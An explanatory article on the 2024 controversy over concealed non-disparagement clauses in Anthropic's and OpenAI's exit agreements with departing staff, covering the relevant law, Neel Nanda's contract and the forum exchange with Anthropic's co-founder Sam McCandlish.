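# Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff and the 2024 controversy

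## How exit agreements restrict criticism, and what OpenAI's agreements did

In mid-2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, acknowledged that it had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. At least some of them had also promised to keep that promise secret. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the company Anthropic's founders came from, had imposed harsher terms on its own departing employees. Both companies had used severance agreements, an ordinary kind of legal contract.

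A severance agreement, or separation agreement, is a contract that an employer offers to a departing employee, normally separate from the one they signed on joining. The company usually offers money that it does not otherwise owe. In return, the employee gives up legal claims against the company, such as a discrimination claim, and often makes promises about what they will say afterwards. The employee can refuse to sign but then does not get the money.

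The dispute that produced the current federal rule on such contracts is a typical example. McLaren Macomb, a hospital, offered severance agreements to eleven employees, and all of them signed. According to Manatt's *NLRB*, a law firm's note on the case, they gave up any claims arising from their employment and agreed not to disparage the hospital or reveal the terms. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that the agreement barred statements that "could disparage or harm the image of the Employer" and let the employees discuss it only with a spouse or a professional adviser.

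That contract contains a non-disparagement clause and a non-disclosure clause. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to make negative statements about a company. It often covers true statements as well as false ones, which is most of its practical value to the company, since defamation law already gives some remedy against damaging falsehoods. A non-disclosure clause forbids revealing specified information, usually trade secrets or the size of the payment, but it can also cover the existence of the contract itself. When it does, the result is a concealed non-disparagement clause, which means the signer may not criticise the company or reveal having agreed not to.

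Suppose twenty engineers leave an invented company, Corvid AI, over two years. Twelve of them liked working there, and eight think it skipped safety tests before a launch. All twenty sign a non-disparagement clause to get severance pay. A journalist who calls them hears some praise, several refusals to comment and no criticism. If she knows about the clause, she can discount the lack of criticism. If the clause is secret, she has no reason to, and her readers will probably conclude that twenty insiders had no serious complaint. Asking the engineers whether they signed anything is unlikely to help, because they can't say yes without breaking the contract. The secrecy also hurts the twelve who liked the company, because people who suspect that such contracts exist have little reason to trust their praise.

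### OpenAI, May 2024

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. Outsiders wondered why former staff said so little about the departures. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) offered an explanation. Piper had seen the exit agreement, which barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI and treated even acknowledging the agreement as a breach.

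OpenAI's agreements carried an unusual penalty. Employees of start-ups take much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights, which vests, or is earned, in stages. Piper reported that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, publicly confirmed that he had given up the prospect of a huge sum to leave without signing. Refusing an ordinary severance agreement means forgoing an extra benefit, but refusing OpenAI's could mean losing equity that employees already regarded as theirs.

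OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. The next day, 18 May, chief executive Sam Altman apologised on social media. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

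Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and made that claim harder to believe. One termination letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, required departing employees to sign the exit agreement within 60 days to keep their vested units. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed employees' equity, and several passages in them gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back or block its sale. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

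Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the clauses, since executives do sign long corporate papers that lawyers have prepared. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the passages could have got there without his knowledge. The accusation resurfaced in April 2025, in a court filing by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In it, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, though he was describing a company where he had worked.

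The leaked papers also showed how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, and when the leavers asked for more time to consult a lawyer, company representatives pushed back and mentioned their equity. When one man held out and hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future "tender offers", the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash, unless he signed. Shares he could not sell would be worth little for the time being, so this put similar pressure on him, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never clawed anything back. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

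### The release and its exception

On 23 May OpenAI confirmed that it was dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the message to former staff, which assured them that the company would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. The release applied "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company and the leaver had each promised not to disparage the other.

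OpenAI did not name the people this left out. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released, wrote that his "strong guess" was that the exception meant the original group who left to found Anthropic, plus perhaps a handful of other senior people. Piper also thought it likely that Anthropic's leaders had mutual agreements. Neither produced a contract, so this remains a guess. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining his departure from OpenAI by asking why one would argue with people when "you don't trust them". The remark is unflattering to OpenAI, but it does not show whether he had such an agreement. He may never have signed one, his obligation may have ended, or he may have judged the remark mild enough to be safe.

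OpenAI did release ordinary former employees, but the terms varied and were sometimes unclear. Several described their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the days after the announcement. In some emails, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI evaluation group METR, noted that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so the legal standing of an email was unclear. Another commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released from the non-disparagement clause but not from the non-disclosure clause. This person could now criticise OpenAI but apparently still could not mention the earlier restriction, and wrote to the company for permission before saying anything.

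The post tried to get around this problem with an approach modelled on the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for user data. If a demand arrives, the company is not allowed to announce it, but it can take the notice down. The post proposed that former OpenAI staff who were free of any such clause say so publicly, since each statement would make the silence of the others more informative. It listed former employees and estimated that over 500 people might have signed, five of whom had publicly reported being released. The list included people whose work involved judging AI companies, such as Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

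The figure of 500 counts people who had left, and nobody had checked it against signed contracts. Three of the people first singled out in the post, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed from the post. The number who had signed was therefore probably lower than 500, so a small number of public confirmations does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had released few people. Piper reported that all of the roughly half a dozen former staff she had already been in touch with later told her that they had been released.

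It is harder to tell how much criticism the clause suppressed. Barnes had signed, and she recalled assuming that it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. As far as she remembered, the fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, researchers kept quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything learned on the inside, and because a lab can informally make life harder for a critic or the critic's colleagues. This is one person's recollection, and she had already sold her shares, but it suggests that deleting non-disparagement clauses removes only part of the pressure.

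### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies broadened the issue beyond OpenAI with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, and that whistleblower law does little to help insiders because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

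The first of their four requests was that companies commit not to make or enforce any agreement that prohibits criticism "for risk-related concerns", and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. A company could meet this request and still forbid departing staff from complaining about their pay or manager. The other requests were for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, for a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets, and for no retaliation against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other routes have failed.

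No current Anthropic employee signed, and the only former one who did was Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind. All six anonymous signatories gave OpenAI as their current or former employer. Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* listed Anthropic among the companies whose current and former staff had signed, based on Nanda's signature alone.

### What the law forbids

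US law has no general ban on non-disparagement clauses. Some states and the federal government have restricted them over the past decade or so, but mostly for sexual harassment claims, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision*.

The broadest federal limit comes from labour law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay, hours and working conditions. In a 2023 case against the hospital McLaren Macomb, the National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, ruled that an employer breaks the law just by offering a severance agreement whose non-disparagement or confidentiality terms are broad enough to interfere with that right. The protection covers non-union workplaces but, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) noted, not supervisors. A federal appeals court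 enforced the Board's order against the hospital in September 2024 without deciding whether the Board's general rule was correct, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged the court to reject the rule.

The rule may not last. Venable reported that the Board applied it again in April 2026, but that two members wrote that they would be open to reconsidering it once there was a three-member majority to do so. On 26 August the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed it among the precedents she wants overturned, and Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* describes a brief she has already filed seeking its reversal. The Board's enlarged Republican majority has since overturned a different precedent, on workers' outbursts. McLaren Macomb still appears to stand as of December 2026. Even if it survives, it fits the AI cases poorly, because a warning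 that a model endangers the public is not obviously a complaint about working conditions, and many senior researchers supervise others.

California's SB 53, which applies specifically to AI companies, was passed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's departing staff signed their agreements. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers of the most advanced models may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. The provision protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people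 inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not protect a researcher who talks to a newspaper or posts criticism on a forum.

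## What Anthropic's agreements said and who is known to have signed

Neel Nanda, the only former Anthropic employee to sign the "Right to Warn" letter, is the only one known to have published wording from an Anthropic exit agreement. He worked there for six months and left in mid-2022. Two years later, after Anthropic released him from the agreement, he posted its non-disparagement clause and the main part of its non-disclosure clause.

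### The wording

Under the non-disparagement clause, "each party agrees" not to make or publish "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, or about its directors, officers or employees. The first "or" means the clause covers disparaging remarks that are true and untrue remarks that do no harm. The clause does not define "disparaging" and sets no limit on audience or period, so read literally, it would cover an accurate complaint to a friend ten years later.

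Once free to speak, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended safety jobs there to several friends. His main worry was the company's willingness to build ever more capable models and so worsen the race between AI developers. He also thought it undervalued having clear public positions on the subject. These criticisms are mild by the standards of the AI debate, but a cautious person bound by the clause would probably not have voiced them.

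The words "each party" make the agreement mutual, so Anthropic also promised not to disparage Nanda. That promise has some value to a researcher looking for his next job. But Anthropic gave up less than Nanda did, because a company seldom has much reason to attack a former researcher in public, while outsiders have good reason to want a former researcher's opinion of the company.

The clause has exceptions, all based on UK law. Nanda could still make a "protected disclosure" under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, the main British whistleblowing law. Part IVA protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, such as crimes, breaches of a legal duty and dangers to health or safety. It protects them much more readily when they go to their employer or a regulator than to a newspaper. Nanda could also report crimes to law enforcement and regulatory breaches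 to a regulator, and take part in investigations of either.

Anthropic conceded little by including these exceptions. According to *Confidentiality*, guidance from Acas, Britain's public advisory body on employment, no employer can use a confidentiality clause to stop a worker from whistleblowing or reporting a crime to the police. The exceptions also don't help someone who thinks a company's lawful conduct is reckless, and much of the argument over AI safety is about such conduct. Nanda's worry about racing would probably not have qualified for them.

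The non-disclosure clause required both Nanda and Anthropic to keep secret the "terms and existence" of the agreement and the circumstances that led to the end of his work there. Nanda negotiated two narrow exceptions, which he has not published and does not think change anything. In June 2024, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to stop making agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism. He was still under a non-disparagement clause with Anthropic at the time, and telling the letter's readers about it would have broken his contract.

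The text refers to "the Consultant's engagement", which suggests that Nanda was formally a contractor, and its exceptions cite British statutes. Anthropic's US agreements may have differed in their exceptions, in whether they were mutual, and in how they described the secrecy. His contract shows what Anthropic was willing to ask of one person in 2022, but it is weaker evidence of what the company asked of everyone else.

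### How Nanda came to sign

Anthropic offered Nanda a cash payment, but he has not published the amount. He held no equity in the company and reported no threats against pay he had already earned. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him. It recommended the lawyer he used but was willing to pay for another of his choice.

Nanda thought it was unusual and good of the company to pay for the lawyer, though it may have been less unusual in Britain than he supposed. Acas says a settlement agreement, the British equivalent of a severance agreement, is valid only if the worker has taken independent advice on the claims they are giving up, and it suggests that employers consider paying for this advice. If those rules applied to a consultant like Nanda, Anthropic needed him to see an adviser but did not have to pay for one. Either way, he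 was treated better than the OpenAI leavers who met resistance when they asked for time to consult a lawyer.

With the lawyer's help he changed some other parts of the agreement, but he did not contest the concealed non-disparagement clause. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the deal. He was not sure what he would do if he had the choice again.

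Kelsey Piper, who broke the OpenAI story, discussed severance with the software writer Patrick McKenzie on his podcast, in the episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. She thought many OpenAI leavers would have turned down an ordinary severance offer, because highly paid AI staff can easily find another job. Judging by Nanda's account, some would have signed anyway. Someone with few complaints about a company gives up little at first by promising not to criticise it, but gives up more if the company changes. Piper gave the example of people who left OpenAI when it was a tiny non-profit and found, seven years later, that they had promised never to criticise a very different organisation.

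### How many people signed

Nobody has published a count of the people who signed these agreements. The broadest evidence is a mid-2024 statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that non-disparagement clauses had been a default part of the company's severance agreements and had also appeared in some employment contracts abroad. If so, anyone who received a severance offer before the company began removing the terms in June 2024 probably received the clause too, and some staff outside the United States would have accepted one on joining. McCandlish gave no figure for either group and did not say how many of the clauses were secret.

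A defaultterm in severance agreements would not reach everyone who leaves, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who resigns often gets nothing to sign. One employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had offered him no agreement and no incentive to accept one. Oliver Habryka, who made the original allegation, asked McCandlish whether people who left voluntarily also received severance offers. The answer greatly affects how many people are likely to have signed, because a young, fast-growing company may dismiss very few people.

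Personnel Today reported that in a 2015 British survey of 471 employers by the research firm XpertHR, only 13% routinely used settlement agreements when people left, and the median number that employers had signed in the past year was three. Anthropic may not resemble these employers, but the figures are a reason not to assume that most people who left Anthropic signed one.

Two current employees also wrote in 2024 that they had no such agreement, one of them after rereading his contract. This is weak evidence, because employees normally see exit papers only when they leave. OpenAI's current staff could have truthfully written the same thing before May 2024.

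Habryka wrote that he knew, from private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign concealed clauses. He refused to estimate how many because he feared exposing confidential information. Nanda does not think he is the person Habryka meant, although he had no clear evidence of another case. If Nanda is right, Anthropic asked at least two people to sign.

In 2025 a critic of Anthropic's leadership, citing unnamed sources, reported that in at least one case an employee objected to the non-disparagement agreement and the company rejected the objection. It is unclear whether that employee went on to sign. The employee was not Nanda, who had not objected, but could be the person Habryka knew about. The individual reports therefore describe two or three people, only one of whom has spoken under his own name. The small number of reports does not show that few people signed,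 because until mid-2024 anyone required to keep the clause secret had to break the agreement to come forward.

### Comparison with OpenAI's terms

The table compares OpenAI's standard agreement with Nanda's, the only Anthropic agreement whose wording is public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (Nanda, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Equity, often worth millions of dollars | A cash payment of unpublished size |
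| Already earned or newly offered | Already earned | Newly offered |
| Secrecy | Terms and payment; even acknowledging the agreement was a breach | Terms, existence and the circumstances of leaving |
| Duration | Lifelong | No end date in the published clauses |
| Exceptions | None in the clause itself | UK whistleblowing, reports to police and regulators, investigations |
| Who made the promise | Usually only the leaver | Both sides |

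The biggest difference is the money. Departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity. McKenzie explained that people in the technology industry regard vested equity as close to salary already in their bank account. Nanda would have given up only a payment he had no other claim to. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, and Habryka knew of no case where it had.

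OpenAI also threatened signers with heavier consequences. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes wording that made anyone who broke the promise liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The clauses Nanda published name no penalty, although a company can sue over a broken contract without one. And OpenAI imposed its terms far more widely. Piper told McKenzie that every former employee she had spoken to from the previous seven or eight years had received them.

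The two companies' restrictions on speech were much more similar. OpenAI's clause covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", while Nanda's agreement with Anthropic covered any disparaging remark, however he made it, so Anthropic's ban was slightly wider on paper. Its exceptions made it narrower in another respect, but British law would have protected most of the disclosures they allowed anyway, just as US law protects some reports to government agencies whatever a contract says.

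### Was this standard practice?

Anthropic's defenders argued that a company could end up with these terms without intending to hide anything. One start-up founder had received two templates for severance letters, one from a leading investor's human-resources team and one from a leading law firm. Both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The law firm's letter banned "false, disparaging or derogatory statements" and required the employee to keep its "terms and contents" confidential.

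The founder also explained why companies want such clauses. People often leave without fully understanding why they lost their job, and the company may be unable to correct them publicly without exposing colleagues' private information or inviting a lawsuit. Keeping the terms secret stops the next person from demanding the same payment. An employee who dislikes the deal can refuse it and lose only a few weeks' or months' pay. Someone at Wave, which makes severance pay conditional on similar clauses, believed the clauses had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases, though the company is not a neutral judge of which criticism was unfair.

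The evidence supports the claim that the clauses are common. Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) reported that US companies usually ask laid-off employees to sign a separation agreement containing one. In the British survey, 93% of employers told XpertHR that their settlement agreements usually included a confidentiality clause, and 68% said they usually included a promise not to make derogatory statements. About half of the employers in the HR Policy Association's *Non Competes Survey Results 2023* (2023), a US survey, said disparaging the company could cost someone money under a forfeiture clause.

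In Britain, even the secrecy about the agreement's existence was ordinary. Acas' *Settlement agreement template* requires both sides to keep the agreement's "existence and terms" confidential, with exceptions for Part IVA disclosures and reports of crimes. The drafter of Nanda's contract cannot have copied the current version, which cites a law from 2024, but the resemblance suggests that the drafter used conventional language.

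The American template is less restrictive than Nanda's contract in two ways. It bans disparagement only to listed audiences, such as the media, colleagues and customers. It also makes the letter's terms confidential but does not mention the letter's existence. Someone who signed it could apparently say "I have a severance agreement", which Nanda could not, and a listener who knew the usual terms could guess the rest.

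The defence also excuses less if Anthropic used the clauses on purpose rather than out of habit. Another participant in the 2024 discussion thought it a lesser fault if a lawyer had put them in a first draft and no departing employee had objected, but much worse if the leadership had kept them after one asked for their removal. The refusal reported in 2025 resembles the worse case, but the report does not identify who refused or why. A refusal by a junior employee following a template would be less damning than one by a founder who had thought about it.

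Habryka's objection does not depend on the company's motives. He accepted that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had not threatened vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad". What a departing employee would lose by refusing to sign determines how fairly the company treats them, but it makes no difference to a reader who notices that a former employee never criticises the company and doesn't know that a contract forbids it.

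He is right about the effect of each signed agreement, but the total effect also depends on how many people sign. People are more likely to refuse a modest cash offer than to give up millions of dollars in equity, and Anthropic seems to have made its offer to a smaller share of departing staff than OpenAI did. Anthropic's agreements therefore probably suppressed less criticism overall, though nobody can tell how much less without a count of signers.

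A common practice can still be harmful. One witness complained to a UK parliamentary committee that confidentiality terms were stopping people from even saying they had a settlement agreement. In the United States, the law firm WSGR noted that the McLaren Macomb ruling applies even if a company never tries to enforce the clauses.

Anthropic could have met most of the founder's concerns without a concealed clause. A participant in the discussion suggested a contract that lets former employees disclose that they were paid not to complain about being fired, and leaves them free to criticise the company years later using public information. Such a contract could still keep the amount secret, so the next person to leave would not know what to ask for.

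## How the agreements became public and how Anthropic answered

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka posted a comment about Anthropic on LessWrong, the forum his organisation runs. He wrote that he was confident, based on private information he could not share, that the company had asked employees to sign concealed non-disparagement clauses like OpenAI's. He said Anthropic had offered at least one person a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might harm its business, and never to mention the promise.

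He did not accuse Anthropic of threatening vested equity, and he gave no names, dates or contract text. He thought the practice was especially bad in a company that presented itself as accountable to its own employees. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he had signed such a clause. A commenter there wrote that this accountability was supposed to come from worried researchers, who would quit and blow the whistle if Anthropic ever behaved badly enough. Researchers who accept a concealed clause when they leave can't easily tell anyone why they quit.

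Habryka's comment originally referred to "employees" without qualification. A full-time Anthropic employee took this to mean all of them, which puzzled him because his own contract had no non-disparagement term. Habryka replied that he had meant at least one employee, apologised, and added "at least some" after others urged him to fix the wording. The corrected claim was much easier to prove because one signed contract with such a term would be enough, and Nanda's contract had one.

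Habryka used "employee" to mean both current and former staff, and explained that the broad wording helped keep his sources anonymous. He later referred to agreements he had "seen", which suggests that he had read contract text rather than just heard a rumour. His description is slightly broader than Nanda's clause, because a neutral fact can harm a business without disparaging it. He may have been paraphrasing loosely or describing a different contract.

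### Did a source break a promise?

One participant worried that Habryka's source might have been bound by a concealed clause and broken a contract by telling him, and asked Habryka to confirm or deny it. The participant opposed Anthropic's work but wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises of secrecy. Habryka declined, citing "glomarization", which means refusing to answer a certain kind of question whatever the truth is, so that the refusal reveals nothing.

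One defence of the hypothetical source was that Anthropic lifted the restriction as soon as it learned of the matter, and so more or less endorsed the breach. A narrower version in the same discussion was that breaking a secret agreement is easier to excuse if you correctly expect the other side to withdraw it once people find out.

I don't think Anthropic's later consent proves much, and the narrower version is the better argument. The company agreed to release people when it was under public pressure, which is poor evidence that it would have agreed beforehand. A source could have asked privately for a release first. Nanda did ask and got one, but only after Habryka's comment had given Anthropic a strong reason to agree. It may also be that nobody broke a promise, since someone who read the offer and refused to sign would not have agreed to its secrecy clause and could have described it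 to Habryka.

### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish answered in two forum comments from a new and unverified account (listed under *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). Because anyone could have opened the account, a reader pointed out that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed on X that the first comment was the company's official position. The ID number of Clark's post shows that he posted it at 21:26 UTC on 4 July 2024, so the first comment was up by then.

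Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter supports that chronology. *AI #72* placed Habryka's disclosure in the previous week, and the issue before it, *AI #71* (2024), appeared on LessWrong on 5 July. Anthropic therefore took only a few days to respond.

McCandlish first denied that the clauses were tied to vested equity, which Habryka had not alleged and no former employee is known to have claimed. He then conceded that Anthropic had used them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts abroad. He said the company had since recognised that using them routinely, "even in these narrow cases", conflicted with its mission, and that it had been reviewing its standard agreements and removing the clauses since 1 June.

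Habryka objected to the word "narrow" because a default in every severance agreement sounded broad to him. He partly withdrew this objection when another participant pointed out that not everyone who leaves is offered severance. He also wrote that putting such a clause in a contract at the start of employment would have been "very weird", and that not even OpenAI had done it. He seems to have overlooked what McCandlish had just admitted on Anthropic's behalf about contracts abroad, which people normally sign when they join. Habryka had not made that allegation himself.

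McCandlish then promised people who had already signed that they were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone raising concerns about safety at the company. He also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point", meaning whether signers could disclose them.

The rest of McCandlish's comment defended the company more broadly. He presented the clauses as one more piece of corporate boilerplate that Anthropic had needed to adjust. His other examples were the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which replaces part of the usual shareholder control, and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risks. He also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the RSP and asked readers to keep pressuring Anthropic and its competitors.

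Zach Stein-Perlman, another LessWrong user, took him at his word and asked Anthropic to publish the trust's governing agreement and to clarify whether the RSP had replaced an earlier policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier with public launches. Another participant welcomed the pressure in this case but thought company staff should be able to discuss one topic without answering for everything else. That seems right to me, because staff who expect to be questioned about everything will probably stop replying.

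A user called aysja criticized the comment more directly, saying that it appeared to answer Habryka but missed his two main points, the secrecy and the money. This is a little harsh about the secrecy, since McCandlish had at least told signers that they could now speak. The criticism about the money is fair, because McCandlish denied any threat to equity but did not discuss the cash that Anthropic had offered people to sign.

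Zvi was milder. He thought it reasonably normal for a business to ask people it had fired to sign a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance, as long as they could disclose the agreement and it made an exception for safety. By that standard Anthropic's new position was acceptable, though he had some worry about who would decide what counted as safety. The old practice did not meet the standard, at least in Nanda's case, because he could not disclose his agreement and it had no general exception for safety.

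### "Unclear on this point"

Habryka objected to the word "unclear". "This seems as far as I can tell a straightforward lie?" he wrote, saying that the agreements he knew about had very clearly forbidden people to mention the non-disparagement clause. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement was explicit and said he saw no way he could have misread it. But he added that he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

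McCandlish replied, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He said the company meant that everyone could now talk about having signed, whether or not a non-disclosure clause had previously stopped them. He added that Anthropic would keep to its own obligations under existing agreements, such as mutual ones. Habryka felt that this did not answer him and asked for a plain, on-the-record confirmation that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign confidential clauses, but no confirmation followed.

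The evidence on whether the original statement was deliberately false is mixed. Anthropic had the contracts and, by its own account, had spent a month reviewing its standard agreements, so somebody there presumably knew what the secrecy clauses required. It also had a possible motive, since "unclear" sounds much better than "secret". But a deliberate lie seems less likely because the same sentence told every signer that they could now speak, and the signers were the people best placed to contradict it, as Nanda promptly did.

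Nanda's suggestion that McCandlish didn't know about such agreements is plausible for his first comment but not for his second. McCandlish was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, a job that doesn't involve reading old severance agreements, and Nanda's was two years old and written around British law. But McCandlish was answering an accusation about exactly this kind of clause, in a statement that Clark endorsed as the company's position, and he could have asked Anthropic's lawyers. By the time of his second comment, Habryka had told him that the agreements were explicit.

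The statement may instead have been true of only some agreements. McCandlish wrote "some previous agreements", and the American template that one start-up founder shared in the thread shows how an agreement could be unclear. Its confidentiality clause does not mention the letter's existence, so a person who signed it could reasonably wonder whether she was allowed to say that she had a non-disparagement clause. If Anthropic's US agreements used similar wording, "unclear" describes them well. One participant similarly guessed that McCandlish was genuinely confused and that Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements with no secrecy requirement.

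I think this is the most likely explanation, perhaps combined with some ignorance about agreements like Nanda's, though nobody can check it until someone publishes a US contract. Even so, the statement wasn't a good one, because someone who read only that sentence would conclude that the worst Anthropic had done was draft a few contracts badly. One critic in the thread was so sure of this that they offered to bet on how a randomly selected reader would interpret it.

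Another participant offered a more cynical defence, arguing that everybody knows what a spokesperson means by "unclear", so the word was not a lie, and that Habryka had already won. People who read a lot of corporate statements may know what it means. But a euphemism also lets a company avoid an explicit admission, which is what Habryka was asking for.

"Misleading" therefore seems fairer than "lie", which requires McCandlish to have known that he was giving a false impression. Habryka hedged his own wording and ended it with a question mark. In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's leadership quoted the passage in full but introduced it as Habryka having noted a "straightforward lie", which presented his question as a finding.

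### Why Anthropic waited

If the date of 1 June is right, Anthropic started changing its agreements about two weeks after the OpenAI story broke and about a month before Habryka wrote about them. It made no public statement during that month. One participant asked McCandlish why Anthropic had taken so long, and thought it should have revealed the practice when the OpenAI news came out, before Habryka made the connection and built up pressure for scrutiny.

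The founder who had shared the templates argued for patience, saying that hardly anyone had paid attention to these clauses until that spring, that legal changes take time, and that Anthropic's problem was much smaller than OpenAI's. This explains well why Anthropic had not finished rewriting its contracts by July, but it explains the company's silence less well, because Anthropic could have emailed former staff to say they could speak without first writing new templates. OpenAI, under much heavier pressure, announced that it was releasing former staff from their clauses six days after Vox's first article.

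The delay mattered in at least one case. Nanda was still bound to secrecy when he signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, three days after the review is supposed to have begun. He wrote that he did not ask Anthropic to release him until after Habryka's thread had started.

The critic from 2025 argued that Anthropic corrected course only after its practice became public. The critic saw this as part of a pattern in which, to save face, the leadership responds to problems that others raise but rarely fixes them on its own initiative. As another example, the critic said that details about the members of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust were not public until people complained.

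The first part of this conflicts with McCandlish's account, and the critic did not address the conflict. The essay reported that Anthropic had "recently" been removing the terms but omitted the 1 June date, the main evidence against the charge. McCandlish is the only source for that date, so a critic could reasonably doubt it, but the essay should have included it. One reader, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but suggested treating the essay as a compilation of links and mostly ignoring the narrative around them.

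A weaker version of the charge is better supported. Anthropic may well have begun to change its contracts without prompting from Habryka, though OpenAI's scandal very likely prompted the change. But the public admission, the general permission to speak and Nanda's release all came after Habryka's comment.

### Questions without a public answer

McCandlish's LessWrong page lists only the two comments. An Anthropic employee did answer detailed questions in the thread about the anonymous reporting line, but several questions about the agreements themselves went unanswered:

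- Did Anthropic ask at least some employees to sign concealed non-disparagement clauses? (Habryka)
- Did non-disclosure clauses cover the non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements? (aysja)
- Did it ask everyone who left to sign, and if not, how did it choose? (aysja)
- What share of past employees received an offer, and did it include people who resigned? (Habryka)
- If it is wrong to ask future employees for this promise, why not free all past employees from it too? (Nanda)
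- Why did Anthropic say nothing when the news about OpenAI broke? (a participant in the thread)

Nanda's contract in effect settles the first of these questions, even if Anthropic never confirms it. The questions about numbers matter more, and Anthropic could answer them without naming anybody, since it should have copies of the signed agreements.

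## What Anthropic changed and what its commitment covers

In July 2024, Anthropic said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements with departing staff. It also said that people who had already signed such terms were free to disclose that fact, and it promised not to enforce the terms against signers who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic.

The change to future contracts applies only to standard agreements, so Anthropic could still negotiate a non-disparagement clause with a particular person. McCandlish described the change as work in progress and gave no completion date.

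People whose contracts required secrecy may now say that they signed a non-disparagement clause, but McCandlish did not mention disclosing anything else. Nanda's contract also required him to keep its terms and the circumstances of his departure secret, and neither of McCandlish's comments clearly allowed someone in that position to publish the wording or the size of the payment.

The assurance about safety is weaker than a release from the clause, because the clause stays in the contract. A signer has to trust that Anthropic will keep its word and agree that a given remark is about safety. OpenAI had told some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce" their clauses. McCandlish's "will not" is firmer but applies only to safety, while OpenAI's message covered all criticism.

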